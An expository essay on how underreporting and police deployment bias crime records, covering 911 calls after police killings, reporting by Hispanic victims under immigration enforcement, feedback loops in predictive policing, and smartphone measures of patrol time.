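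The original team accepted the point about the outlier but replied in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020) that they would expect stable calls if reporting had fallen. The story appeared in February, when crime and calls are at their lowest. Recorded crime then rose as the weather warmed, but calls did not keep pace. After dropping the outlier and controlling for weekly temperature, they again found a significant decline, but it was shorter, with calls returning to the expected level within a few months.

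The two sides agree that the number of calls hardly moved in the weeks after the story but disagree about how much it should have risen. The data are poorly suited to settling that because they begin only eleven months before the story, so they include just one earlier spring from which to estimate how quickly calls normally climb. The control for crime comes from police records, which also shrink when people stop calling. Desmond and colleagues argued that this makes their estimate too small, since some of the crime that followed would have gone unrecorded. The one measure they had that hardly depends on calls was homicide. Milwaukee had 87 killings from March to August 2005, 32% more than in the same months of other years, but that is too few to show how reporting changed in each neighborhood.

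They also found that calls in Milwaukee fell after the local press reported the beating of Danyall Simpson and after New York officers killed Sean Bell, but rose after an officer killed Oscar Grant in Oakland.

### Thirteen cities after the murder of George Floyd

Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2024), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, used gunshot sensors to measure gunfire independently of 911 calls. Their 2020 data include 12.1 million police-related 911 calls and 55,523 detected shots from 13 cities, among them New York, Washington, Baltimore, Milwaukee and Minneapolis, but cover only the census tracts where sensors had detected gunfire. They compared calls per detected shot in the 73 days before a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd on May 25 with the 73 days after. The first period begins with the declaration of the COVID-19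 national emergency, so both periods fall within the pandemic.

Calls per shot fell by more than 60%. When they repeated the calculation for 1,000 randomly chosen dates in the year before the murder, only 3% gave a drop as large. The size of the drop depends heavily on which calls and which benchmark go into the ratio:

| Ratio | Drop after the murder |
|---|---|
| All police-related calls per gun death or injury | 75% |
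| All police-related calls per detected shot | 63% |
| The same, without calls likely to come from officers | 57% |
| All police-related calls per detected shot or automatic alarm | 31% |
| Calls about shots fired per detected shot | 22% |

The study's main figure, the ratio of 911 calls to detected shots, uses all calls because cities classify calls differently and because Ang and colleagues also wanted a measure of general cooperation with the police. But there were roughly 150 calls for every detected shot, so nearly all of them concerned something else, which makes the ratio misleading. Suppose a neighborhood has 10 shootings and 1,500 calls in a week, 10 of them about the shootings. If shootings double and residents report everything exactly as before, there will be 20 shootings and 1,510 calls, and the ratio will drop from 150 to about 75.

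In 2020, detected shots more than doubled in the weeks after the murder, while calls fell by nearly 25%. The doubling alone would have halved the ratio of calls to detected shots. The 22% drop is more informative because calls about shots fired are a better match for detected shots. Its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 35%. Calls about shots fired increased for about four weeks during the protests and then fell quickly.

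Fireworks could also account for some of the 22% drop. People set off an unusual number of them in the summer of 2020, and the study excluded only the Fourth of July and the New Year's holidays. If fireworks had raised the number of alerts by 28% and nobody had called about them, the ratio would have dropped by 22% with no change in how residents responded to gunfire. Much of the increase in detected gunfire was real, though, since gun deaths and injuries, which don't depend on sensors, also surged after the murder.

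City Journal, a magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, objected that the ratio may have fallen because police were less active rather than because residents trusted them less. If officers patrolled less and gunfire rose as a result, calls per shot would fall even if residents trusted the police as much as before. Ang and colleagues found little change in response times in the three cities where they could measure them, but they acknowledge that reduced policing may have contributed to the gunfire.

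They also looked for evidence of distrust in the NCVS. Victims in 2020 gave distrust of the police as the main reason for not reporting about 13% of incidents, and the share was 1.6 percentage points higher after May. The increase supports the idea that distrust rose, but it is small compared with a 63% drop in calls per shot.

Calls per shot fell by similar proportions in majority-White, majority-Black and majority-Hispanic tracts, and the drop in White tracts was at least as large as in the others. There were too few majority-Asian tracts to show a clear trend. If reporting falls by the same proportion everywhere, the relative disparity in recorded crime stays the same. For example, if recorded counts in two neighborhoods fell from 60 and 40 to 48 and 32, the first would still be 50% higher. The murder may therefore have made police data less complete without making them more racially skewed.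 But this comparison uses all calls, so if gunfire rose more in some neighborhoods than in others, that could hide a difference in reporting.

Other police killings had smaller effects or none. In an earlier draft, Ang and colleagues (2023) found a large drop in calls per shot after an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, but little change after killings that got less attention. They extended the data to April 2021, when a jury convicted the officer who had murdered Floyd, and found that calls per shot had still not recovered. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) studied 57 police shootings in Minneapolis between 2009 and 2019, mostly of Black people. Gunfire increased by 3 to 6% on the affected blocks while 911 calls about it did not change, so residents reported a slightly smaller share of it.

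### The opposite result in New York

In *Changes in public–police cooperation following the murder of George Floyd*, Brantingham, Mohler and MacDonald examined the same event in Los Angeles and New York without counting gunshots. They sorted about 4 million calls from the public, made between 2019 and late 2021, by week, census tract and type of complaint. They then tested whether the number of calls jumped in the week of the murder. The pandemic is unlikely to distort this comparison because it was under way both just before and just after that week.

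In New York, calls about violence, property crime and disorder all rose. Calls about violence rose most in majority-Black tracts, by about half a call per tract per week, and calls about property crime rose most in majority-White tracts. In Los Angeles, calls about violence did not change significantly in any group of tracts, while calls about disorder, such as disputes and vandalism, fell in majority-White tracts. All these changes were short-lived.

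New York is also one of the 13 cities with sensors, and there Ang and colleagues found that calls per shot fell by nearly half. The two results are compatible because calls can rise more slowly than shootings. If a neighborhood goes from 10 shootings and 10 calls to 20 shootings and 12 calls, residents are calling more often but reporting a smaller share of the gunfire. The studies also cover different tracts and different types of calls. Neither study supports the idea that Black New Yorkers in particular stopped calling the police.

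### False alerts and the placement of sensors

Nobody knows how many alerts are false. SoundThinking puts the rate at 0.5%, citing an analytics firm. *ShotSpotter and the Misfires of Gunshot Detection Technology*, from S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against police surveillance, states that more than 90% of police responses to alerts appear to be useless. The figures differ partly because an alert is neither confirmed nor refuted when officers find nothing. VerBruggen (2025), of the Manhattan Institute, concludes that few alerts are demonstrably wrong but many lead to no evidence of a gunshot. Neither figure gives the share of alerts that are real, which an audit of reporting needs.

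ShotSpotter's critics and defenders agree more about where the sensors are. VerBruggen finds that cities tend to install them in the areas with the worst gun violence, which are disproportionately minority. In the 13 cities, the average tract with sensors was 38% Black, 28% Hispanic, 23% White and 8% Asian, compared with 25% Black, 25% Hispanic, 34% White and 12% Asian for all tracts.

The few majority-White tracts with sensors are probably unusual, because most quiet White neighborhoods have none. One reason is that a square mile of coverage costs a city $65,000 to $90,000 a year, according to estimates that Ang and colleagues cite. If cities use police records to decide where gun violence is worst, a neighborhood where people rarely report gunfire may never get sensors, and its low reporting rate would then never appear in this kind of study. Some cities have given up their sensors, including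 Chicago, according to City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026). Studies of Hispanic residents' reporting have relied on other data, as in research on immigration enforcement in Dallas.

How often people report gunfire is also a poor guide to how often they report other crimes. Most people who call about a shot have only heard it, while the victim usually decides whether to report a burglary. Someone who has learned to ignore distant gunshots may still call about a break-in. Brantingham, Mohler and MacDonald cite research showing that residents make the fewest calls per shot where gunfire is most common, perhaps because they have become used to it. If cities with more gunfire also have more Black residents, calls per shot will be lower in Black neighborhoods even if Black victims report burglaries and assaults as often as other victims, or more often, as they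 do in the national survey.

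## Crime reporting by Hispanic residents under immigration enforcement

A woman without legal immigration status whose home is burglarized may not call the police, because she would have to give an officer her name and address and may fear that immigration authorities will learn them. Her husband, a US citizen, may hesitate to call for the same reason. If neither reports the burglary, it never enters the city's crime data. More families may make this choice when deportations increase, so recorded burglaries can fall in Hispanic neighborhoods even when the actual number stays the same.

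*Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst 2024) cites a 2012 survey in which 44% of Latinos said they would be less likely to contact the police after a crime, because officers might ask about their immigration status or that of people they know. The share was 70% among unauthorized immigrants and 28% among Latinos born in the United States. The survey recorded what people expected to do, so researchers have studied changes in immigration enforcement to learn what people actually did.

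### Dallas after a change in deportation priorities

Under Secure Communities, a federal program that began in 2008, the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail went to the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could then ask the jail to hold anyone it might deport. About 20% of the people jails handed over to ICE had no criminal charge or conviction. Many police chiefs complained that the program made immigrants afraid of their officers, and the government suspended it in November 2014. The Priority Enforcement Program replaced it in July 2015 and directed ICE toward people convicted of serious crimes. This gave unauthorized immigrants with clean records less to fear from calling the police, but did not change the risk of deportation for robbers.

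Jácome (2022), in *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting*, used this change to study Dallas, where about 40% of residents are Hispanic. Dallas police files list the ethnicity and full name of the person who reported each crime, information that most departments either don't record reliably or won't release. Jácome compared the change in the number of crimes reported by Hispanic people with the change for Black and White people in the same census tract, from mid-2014 to the end of 2016. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a cold winter, doesn't affect the comparison.

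After the new program began, reports of violent and property crime by Hispanic residents rose by about 4% relative to reports by their neighbors. That is 0.6 more reports per tract per quarter, or about 1,200 across the city in a year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about zero to 7%. The estimate hardly changed when Jácome identified Hispanic residents by surname instead of the officer's label, so a change in how officers recorded ethnicity does not explain the increase.

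The police file contains only reports, so the 4% increase could reflect more reporting, more crime or both. Jácome argues that crime against Hispanic residents probably fell, because victims who call the police make offenders easier to catch. In that case, the reporting rate rose by more than 4%. If crimes against Hispanic residents fell by 2% relative to crimes against their neighbors, for example, the reporting rate must have risen by about 6%.

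Several checks support this reading. Among crimes reported by Black and White residents, the share of suspects and arrestees who were Hispanic stayed about the same, which suggests Hispanic offenders had not become more active. Census and school enrollment data show no sudden growth in the Hispanic population. Murder, which rarely goes unreported, did not change measurably, but this check is weak because the average tract had 0.05 murders per quarter, too few for the method to detect a 4% change.

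Other results fit the explanation less well. The rise in reporting was about the same in tracts with many Latin American noncitizens as in tracts with few, although fear of deportation should matter most where there are many. Jácome suggests that residents of those tracts may have other reasons to avoid the police, such as protecting relatives. Reports of noncriminal events, including car accidents and animal bites, rose by 8%. Hispanic residents may have become more comfortable with the police, or they may have gone out more, in which case they may also have had more thefts to report.

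The increase came from reports of burglary, robbery, theft and car theft, which together rose by 4.4%. Reports of other serious crimes, mostly assaults, fell by 2.1%, well within the margin of error. A lower risk of deportation may have made more difference to victims of theft because they can hope to recover their property. If the change came entirely from unauthorized immigrants, who make up roughly a quarter of the city's Hispanic residents, their reports would have risen by about 16%.

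### Secure Communities and the national survey

Gonçalves and colleagues studied the earlier program, Secure Communities, using a restricted version of the national victimization survey that lists each respondent's county. The survey also covers unreported crimes.

The government could not start the program everywhere at once, so counties joined between October 2008 and January 2013. The order had little to do with local crime rates. Gonçalves and colleagues compared Hispanic respondents in counties that had joined with those in the last quarter of counties to join, before and after the program reached the first group. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The study leaves out counties on the southern border, three states that resisted the program and counties with fewer than 100,000 people.

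| Hispanic respondents | Before the program | Change over the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| Suffered a crime in a given month | 0.9% | up 0.15 points, or 16% |
| Reported the crime, among victims | about 33% | down 9.5 points, or about 30% |
| Suffered a crime and reported it | about 0.3% | no clear change |

The last row shows what a police department would have noticed. Earlier studies based on police data found that the program had no effect on crime, and the survey gives the same result when only reported crimes are counted. But more Hispanic people became victims, and a smaller share of those victims called the police. Neither rate changed among non-Hispanic respondents. If the effect was the same in the counties that the study left out, the program led to about 1.3 million additional crimes against Hispanic people in two years.

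The estimates are not fully consistent. A 16% rise in crime and a 30% fall in reporting would reduce reported crime by about 19%, but the survey shows no such drop. The fall in reporting may therefore have been smaller than 30%, or the rise in crime larger than 16%, though the direction of each change is more certain than its size.

Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that crime rose because offenders were less likely to be arrested when victims did not report crimes. Crime also rose more in counties where reporting fell more. Another possibility is that the deportations left Hispanic families poorer and pushed some people into crime. There were more than 400,000 deportations between 2008 and 2014, according to EconoFact's *Can Heightened Immigration Enforcement Increase Crime?* (2025). The team found that the Hispanic share of arrests fell in a set of 75 cities, which is evidence against the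 poverty explanation. But that evidence is imperfect, because Hispanic offenders often choose Hispanic victims. If those victims reported fewer crimes, arrests of Hispanic offenders would fall even if those offenders committed just as many crimes.

*Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), the newest version of the paper, estimates that a 10% fall in reporting raises crime by 7.9%. The estimate in the 2024 draft was about 5%.

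*Are Immigrants Less Willing to Report Crime?*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, challenges the assumption that immigrants are reluctant to call the police. The center favors less immigration and has argued that there is therefore no point in sanctuary policies, which limit how far local police cooperate with federal immigration officials. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *When immigrants are and aren't afraid of reporting crime* objects that the data cannot support conclusions about domestic violence, a major reason for these policies. National averages are also the wrong test of whether enforcement matters. They suggest that Hispanic victims report crimes about as often as White victims over many years, but Hispanic victims can still report far fewer when deportations increase.

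### A synthetic population for ten police jurisdictions

With funding from the National Institute of Justice, researchers at RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, asked whether neighborhoods with more unauthorized immigrants have more crime once differences in reporting are taken into account. The census does not ask about legal status, so Inkpen, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Research into Immigration and Crime*, had to estimate how many unauthorized immigrants lived in each census tract. They did so in four steps:

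1. They took 13,732 noncitizens from a Census Bureau survey that asks about immigration status. They labeled as unauthorized those who had never gained permanent residence and showed no other sign of legal status, such as military service or a specialized profession that usually requires a visa. About 19% fell into this group.
2. They trained a model to predict the label from traits such as age, education, income, English proficiency, region of birth and years in the country.
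3. They built a synthetic population, a list of invented people for each tract whose combined traits match the tract's published census figures.
4. They used the model to give each invented person a probability of being unauthorized, drew labels at random many times according to those probabilities, and averaged the counts.

The model is fairly rough. Presented with one unauthorized and one legal noncitizen, it would assign the unauthorized person the higher probability about 74% of the time. Its estimates were close to those of the Migration Policy Institute and the Pew Research Center for whole states, and they roughly matched tax filings by people without Social Security numbers in Texas counties. But the study used estimates for individual tracts, and nobody can check those because no outside counts exist at that level.

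The team then compared these estimates with the 2019 records of ten police agencies. After controlling for income, unemployment, housing and other traits, they found no significant relationship between a tract's share of unauthorized immigrants and its recorded rates of drug, property or violent crime. Two results for individual cities were significant, but the team discounted them because 36 tests are likely to produce one or two such results by chance.

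To account for reporting, the team added an index that compares calls to the police with recorded incidents in each tract. A score of 0.5 means equal numbers of both, and a higher score means more calls than incidents. The index can't detect crimes that go unreported because residents fear deportation. If residents report about 60 of 100 burglaries in one tract and about 20 of 100 in another, and officers record every call, both tracts score 0.5.

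The lack of a relationship is therefore hard to interpret. Tracts with more unauthorized immigrants may have no more crime than others, or they may have more crime and less reporting. Underreporting may also explain part of another finding, that in cities where immigration is fairly recent, tracts with more legal immigrants had less recorded crime of all three kinds. Inkpen and colleagues cite research showing that immigrant neighborhoods in such cities report crime substantially less often than others.

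A newer study by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, Stanford and the University of Akron found that crime rates fell in neighborhoods where the undocumented population grew, as Amistoso (2026) reported in *New Study*. If those rates rely on police records, the decline could partly reflect fewer reports to police.

The RTI team also studied the U visa, which Congress created in 2000 so that immigrant victims of serious crimes could help the police without fear. They estimated that unauthorized immigrants in one southeastern city suffered 1,067 aggravated assaults, domestic violence offenses and cases of child abuse in 2019, of which 686 would have qualified. Victims made 36 requests for the police certification that an application requires. The estimate assumes that unauthorized immigrants are victims as often as their neighbors and uses only recorded crimes, so the real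 number of eligible victims could be quite different. Victims may also see little point in applying, since the government grants 10,000 of these visas a year and the wait can last a decade.

### The enforcement drives of 2025 and 2026

ICE arrested an average of 558 Latinos a day in the first 100 days of President Trump's second term, up from 276 a day in the previous year, according to UCLA Luskin's *Unseen* (2025). Arrests jumped again in late May 2025, when the White House set a target of 3,000 a day. If victims responded as they did to Secure Communities, reporting should have fallen sharply. Police figures from heavily Hispanic places did fall, but the table has no benchmark for any of these declines, so they show fewer calls or records, not necessarily a lower reporting rate.

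| Place and period | What fell | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, two weeks after June 6, 2025 | Police calls for service, by 28% | Same days in 2024 |
| Los Angeles, late June and early July 2025 | Police calls for service, by about 5% | Same period in 2024 |
| McAllen and Brownsville, Texas, 2025 | Recorded crime, by 21% in each city | 13% fall across Texas |

Immigration raids began in Los Angeles on June 6, 2025. Officers responded to about 44,000 calls in the next two weeks, compared with nearly 61,000 a year earlier, according to a Los Angeles Times analysis that also ran in The Denver Gazette as *After ICE raids surged this summer, calls to LAPD plummeted* (2025). The data include only calls to which the department typically sent a car, and police on alert for large protests left many less urgent calls unanswered. The 5% difference that remained after normal operations resumed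 is probably a better guide to residents' behavior.

The drop was smaller in the nine police districts where most residents are Latino than in the rest of the city, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of deportation were the main cause. Domestic violence calls fit that explanation better, because they kept declining after other family-related calls had begun to recover, and they stayed low in the mostly Latino districts.

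The city's police chief gave a similar warning in 2017, saying that Latinos had reported 25% fewer sexual assaults and 10% fewer cases of domestic violence that year, LAist reported. No other group had comparable declines. This makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation, but assaults on Latinos may still have fallen.

Some of the 2025 decline in Los Angeles may have been a real drop in crime. *Homicides fall to lowest level since 1966 in city of LA* (Stoltze, 2026) reports 230 homicides in 2025, 54 fewer than in 2024. Few homicides go unrecorded, so this suggests serious violence did fall, though it is weak evidence about burglary or domestic abuse. The raids also changed where people spent their time. Weekend visits to Los Angeles County's regional parks fell after the raids, according to the UCLA Latino Policy & Politics Institute's *Fewer Families in the Park* (2026). In the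 Chicago area, phone location data show that travel between immigrant and other neighborhoods collapsed soon after Trump took office, according to NPR's *New report shows the economic toll of ICE raids* (2026). People who stay home are less likely to be robbed on the street or burgled, so crime and calls could both fall even if victims were as willing to report as before. Staying home does not protect them from a violent partner, which is another reason to take the fall in domestic violence calls seriously.

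The Texas figures are just as ambiguous. McAllen's police chief attributed the city's 21% drop in recorded crime to population growth and a community that reports potential crimes, according to The Texas Tribune. If crime in McAllen had fallen by the statewide 13%, a 9% drop in the reporting rate would account for the rest. A larger real decline in crime could also explain the 21% drop.

The national survey could provide the missing benchmark, but the method that worked for Secure Communities will be harder to repeat because it relied on comparisons with counties that had not yet joined the program, and arrests in 2025 rose across the country at once. Researchers could still compare places with concentrated raids, such as Los Angeles, with places that had fewer raids, if the survey includes enough Hispanic victims in each.

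### Corrections that go out of date

Reporting rates can change within months. Under Secure Communities, they fell soon after a county joined. In Dallas, reports by Hispanic residents rose in the quarter when the new program officially began, although the government had announced it eight months earlier and ICE was already requesting fewer detentions. Victims seem to respond to what they have heard about enforcement, which neither police nor ICE records measure. Ang and colleagues also found that 911 calls per gunshot fell within weeks in 2020.

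Correcting police data with a reporting rate from an earlier year can give the wrong crime trend when immigration enforcement changes how often residents report crime. Suppose a mostly Hispanic neighborhood had 100 property crimes last year and residents reported 36% of them, so police recorded 36. Immigration raids then begin, crime rises to 120, and the reporting rate falls to 30%. Police again record 36 crimes. Dividing by last year's rate gives an estimate of 100, which misses the 20% increase. A forecast based on the uncorrected records would miss it too. The same correction can show a false increase when enforcement eases. If crime stays at 100 but reporting rises from 36% to 40%, the estimate rises to 111.

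Hot spot maps have the same weakness. According to *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), reporting biases vary between places and over time, which makes it harder to generalize from incident reports to true crime. Adding year to a reporting model does not solve this if reporting changes in only one group. The Secure Communities estimates show a large fall in reporting among Hispanic victims and none among others, so a single yearly adjustment would be too small for Hispanic victims and too large for the rest.

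Updating each group's reporting rate every year would not be enough either, because a single year of the national survey gives such an imprecise rate for Hispanic victims that a fall as large as the one under Secure Communities could easily go unnoticed. Gonçalves and colleagues could detect that fall because they pooled ten years of interviews, and they were still revising their estimates more than a decade after the government first suspended the program.

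## Drug arrests in Oakland and police patrols in 21 cities

Burglaries can go unrecorded when victims who fear deportation don't call the police, but the number of recorded drug offenses depends mostly on where officers look. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study of marijuana arrests in New York City. Police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003, after the department began to crack down on minor offenses. Marijuana use can't have grown 21-fold in nine years. Arrests by transit officers fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003, while arrests by public housing officers rose from none in 1994 to 3,769 in 2003. On a crime map, marijuana offenses would appear to have moved from the transit system to public housing.

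### Where Oakland's drug users live

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) built a benchmark for Oakland, California, to measure how much drug records differ from drug use. They worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights violations.

They started with a synthetic population of the city, much like the one RTI later built to study immigration. They then estimated how many of these synthetic residents used illegal drugs, based on the traits of drug users in the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Adding up the users in each square of a fine grid gave a map of drug use that did not rely on police data.

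On that map, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. Some squares had more users mainly because more people lived there. But in the 2010 police records, drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and not White. These neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters. The article calls the records arrests, but Lum explains in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they also include incidents in which police arrested nobody.

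The main weakness of the benchmark is that it counts drug users where they live, while police record an offense where they find it. If people from all over Oakland bought drugs on a few corners of International Boulevard, police would record many offenses there even if they were equally watchful everywhere. Lum replies that people mostly use drugs indoors, in homes or at parties, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than selling to happen near home. But patrols find drugs mostly in public places, and Butcher and colleagues found that poor young Black men are much more likely than poor young White men to buy marijuana in such places. A benchmark of public drug dealing would therefore probably narrow Oakland's 200-fold gap, but it seems unlikely to close it.

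The benchmark also assumes that people in Oakland use drugs at the same rates as similar people elsewhere. It counts users rather than offenses, so someone who smokes marijuana once a month counts the same as someone who uses heroin every day.

### Running PredPol on the records

Lum and Isaac next tested what predictive software would do with these records. PredPol had published its algorithm, which adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks to predict the rate of crime in each small cell of a city:

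**predicted rate = μ + the sum, over past recorded crimes in the cell, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)**

Here μ is the cell's usual rate, θ is the expected number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. Only crimes that police recorded add to the rate. Suppose μ is 0.05 crimes a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A crime recorded yesterday adds 0.027 to the rate and one from ten days ago adds 0.011, which brings it to about 0.088.

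Researchers ran a predictive policing algorithm on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011 and noted which map squares it flagged for extra patrols. The flagged squares were largely those where police had already recorded the most drug crime. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

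The study gives no separate rate for Hispanic residents. If the synthetic population followed the census, which treats Hispanic origin as an ethnicity rather than a race, Hispanic residents are spread across all three groups. The figure of 1.5 also combines Asian residents with everyone else who is neither Black nor White, so it doesn't show the rate for any one of those groups.

Some of the concentration comes from ranking the squares, not from bias in the records. Software that flags only the highest-scoring squares turns a small difference in scores into an all-or-nothing difference in patrols. In the example of Tracts A and B, with 60 and 40 recorded burglaries, a department with one extra patrol would send it to Tract A every day. With perfect data, the ranking would still concentrate patrols, but in the places with the most drug use, which in Oakland were mostly the places with the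 most people.

Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported that Oakland's police didn't use PredPol, although the mayor had repeatedly sought money to buy it. The targeting rates therefore describe what the software would have recommended if the department had used it for drug crime.

Lum and Isaac also simulated what might happen if patrols found more crime wherever the software sent them. Each day they added 20% to the drug crimes in the flagged squares and fed the larger numbers back into the algorithm. The gap between the predicted crime rates in flagged squares and elsewhere kept growing. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can show that a feedback loop is possible but not how strong one would be in practice.

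### The feedback loop as an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out mathematically when such a loop develops. It uses an urn model, in which probability theorists represent self-reinforcing processes as draws of colored balls from a container.

In the simplest version, red balls stand for recorded crimes in Tract A and black balls for recorded crimes in Tract B. Every morning a commander draws a ball at random, sends the only patrol to the tract of that color, and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the commander adds another ball of the same color. Suppose the tracts have equal crime, and patrols find something on half of their visits to either one, but the file starts with 6 crimes in Tract A and 4 in Tract B. The first few days might go like this:

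| Day | Patrol goes to | Finds a crime? | Balls for A and B | Chance of going to A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 6 and 4 | 60% |
| 1 | A | Yes | 7 and 4 | 64% |
| 2 | A | Yes | 8 and 4 | 67% |
| 3 | B | No | 8 and 4 | 67% |
| 4 | A | Yes | 9 and 4 | 69% |

If the patrol had instead gone to Tract B on the first day and found a crime, the chance of going to Tract A would have fallen to 55%. Averaged over many possible runs, that chance stays at 60%. Each run eventually settles on some share of patrols for Tract A, and the likely range of that share depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With 60 and 40 balls, most runs would settle between 50% and 70%. When crime is equal, patrols on average neither worsen nor correct the original error in the file.

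The outcome is more extreme when the areas' crime rates differ. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the second area, whereas a fair division would send about 52% there.

However, this result describes the very long run. If each area starts with 100 balls and the commander never removes any, a typical run would take billions of years to send 90% of patrols to the second area. Old crimes soon vastly outnumber new ones, so each new find changes the proportions less. Software that discards old crimes is much more prone to runaway feedback because recent finds keep their influence. Ensign and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day.

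That version used numbers from Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The area with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 balls, the next with 379, and a randomly chosen area with 7. Their estimated daily drug incidents were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36, respectively. The busiest area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. Patrols in proportion to drug use would give the busiest area 56.7% of visits when paired with the second-busiest area and 61.0% when paired with the random one, but in the simulations it ended up with all of them.

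Victim reports weaken the loop because they arrive from both areas wherever the patrol goes. Ensign and colleagues added them at the same weight as the crimes that police discovered. The patrols came closer to the right division but still missed it. The last column of this table comes from solving their formula with the Oakland rates:

| Busiest area paired with | Share of patrols in line with drug use | Long-run share, discovered crime only | Long-run share, half victim-reported |
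|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest area | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Random area | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

The error falls from 43 percentage points to about 3 in the first pairing, and from 39 points to about 5 in the second. According to Ensign and colleagues, the loop has little effect if police-discovered crimes carry little weight compared with victim-reported ones, or if the data include some victim reports and officers would find crime at similar rates in both areas. The second exception is of little use to a police department, because predictions are most valuable where crime differs between places.

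These figures are based on the assumptions that victims in both areas report the same share of crimes and that patrols find crime without preventing any. If officers deter drug dealing on the streets they watch, they will find less of it there over time, and the loop will weaken. If dealers move a few blocks away, recorded crime may shift there too.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that discards police-discovered crimes in proportion to how often officers visit an area. Suppose two areas have equal crime, and police make 90 visits to one and 10 to the other. If half of the visits turn up a crime, police find 45 crimes in the first area and 5 in the second. Keeping 10% of the first group and 90% of the second leaves 4.5 in each. The team tested the correction on the urn and on PredPol's published algorithm, with 300 simulated years for each pair of Oakland areas. Without the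 correction, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right division. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the right division.

According to The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, PredPol's founders studied real arrests in Los Angeles. They reported that people of color made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. This suggests that the software did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts did. But it is weak evidence that either method was fair, because software and analysts that use the same police records can share the same errors.

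### Tracking officers by their phones

The correction works only if a department knows where its officers spend their time, and few departments record this in detail. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) measured where officers spend their time without the departments' help, using anonymous location data from more than 50 million phones between February and November 2017.

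They identified officers in four steps:

1. They outlined the buildings of 316 police stations in 21 of the largest US cities.
2. They took any phone that appeared inside a station on at least five days in a month to belong to a police employee.
3. They treated the place outside the station where the phone appeared most often as the owner's home.
4. They looked for days on which the phone went from home to a station, around the city, back to a station and home again. They counted the time between the station visits as a patrol shift if it lasted at least four hours.

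This gave 9,833 officers, whose shifts averaged about eight hours. Chen and colleagues added up the hours these officers spent in each census block group, an area of roughly 1,000 residents. They left out moments when a phone was moving faster than 50 miles an hour, since an officer driving that fast on a highway isn't patrolling the surrounding area.

The method will misclassify some people. A civilian employee who drives around the city for work could look like a patrol officer, and the method misses officers whose apps don't share location. The number of officers identified from phones in each city had a correlation of 0.98 with the FBI's count, but much of that agreement arises because bigger cities have more of both. For officers per resident, the correlation was 0.49. In New York, the phone-based count of officers living in each zip code had a correlation of 0.71 with the department's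 own list of where officers live.

The table shows how much more time officers spent in a neighborhood for each 10 percentage points that a group added to its population.

| Comparison | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neighborhoods in the 21 cities | 3.6% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Neighborhoods in the same city | 5.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Same city, with controls for neighborhood traits | 3.4% | 2.7% | −0.6% |

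The first figure, 0.36% more police time for each additional percentage point of Black residents, is the study's main result. The second row removes differences between cities, such as the size of their police forces. The third row also adjusts for population, education, income, the share of residents who returned their census forms, the distance to the nearest homicide in 2016 and the number of homicides that year. These traits explain about a third of the extra police time in neighborhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents, and all of it in neighborhoods with more Asian residents, where the remaining difference is not statistically significant.

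Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to decisions by commanders and officers, but some of it could come from residents' calls. They measured crime by homicides, which rarely go unrecorded. But most block groups have none in a given year, so homicide counts are a poor measure of how often people ask for help with a fight or a burglary. In the national survey, Black victims reported violent crime at least as often as White victims in recent years. If they also had more crimes to report, officers would spend more time in Black neighborhoods answering calls. The results changed little when the researchers tried several years of homicides and, in New York, calls to 311, the city's line for non-emergency complaints. They did not test 911 calls in the published study.

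Patrol disparities also differ a great deal between cities. In Boston, officers spent about the same amount of time in the neighborhoods with the largest Black shares as in those with the largest White shares. In Charlotte, the Black neighborhoods had over 100 more hours of policing, but neighborhood traits explained almost all of the gap. The gap in Austin was smaller, yet adding race to the model increased the variation it explained by 27%. A single national figure for patrols would therefore be a poor way to correct any one city's data.

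### From patrols to arrests

Six of the cities, including New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, publish the locations of arrests. In these cities, a neighborhood whose Black share was 10 percentage points higher had 21% more arrests, or 15% more with neighborhood traits held constant. Chen and colleagues attribute 57% of this remaining gap to the time officers spent in a neighborhood and 43% to the number of arrests they made per hour there. For Hispanic neighborhoods, they attribute 62% of the corresponding gap to patrol time.

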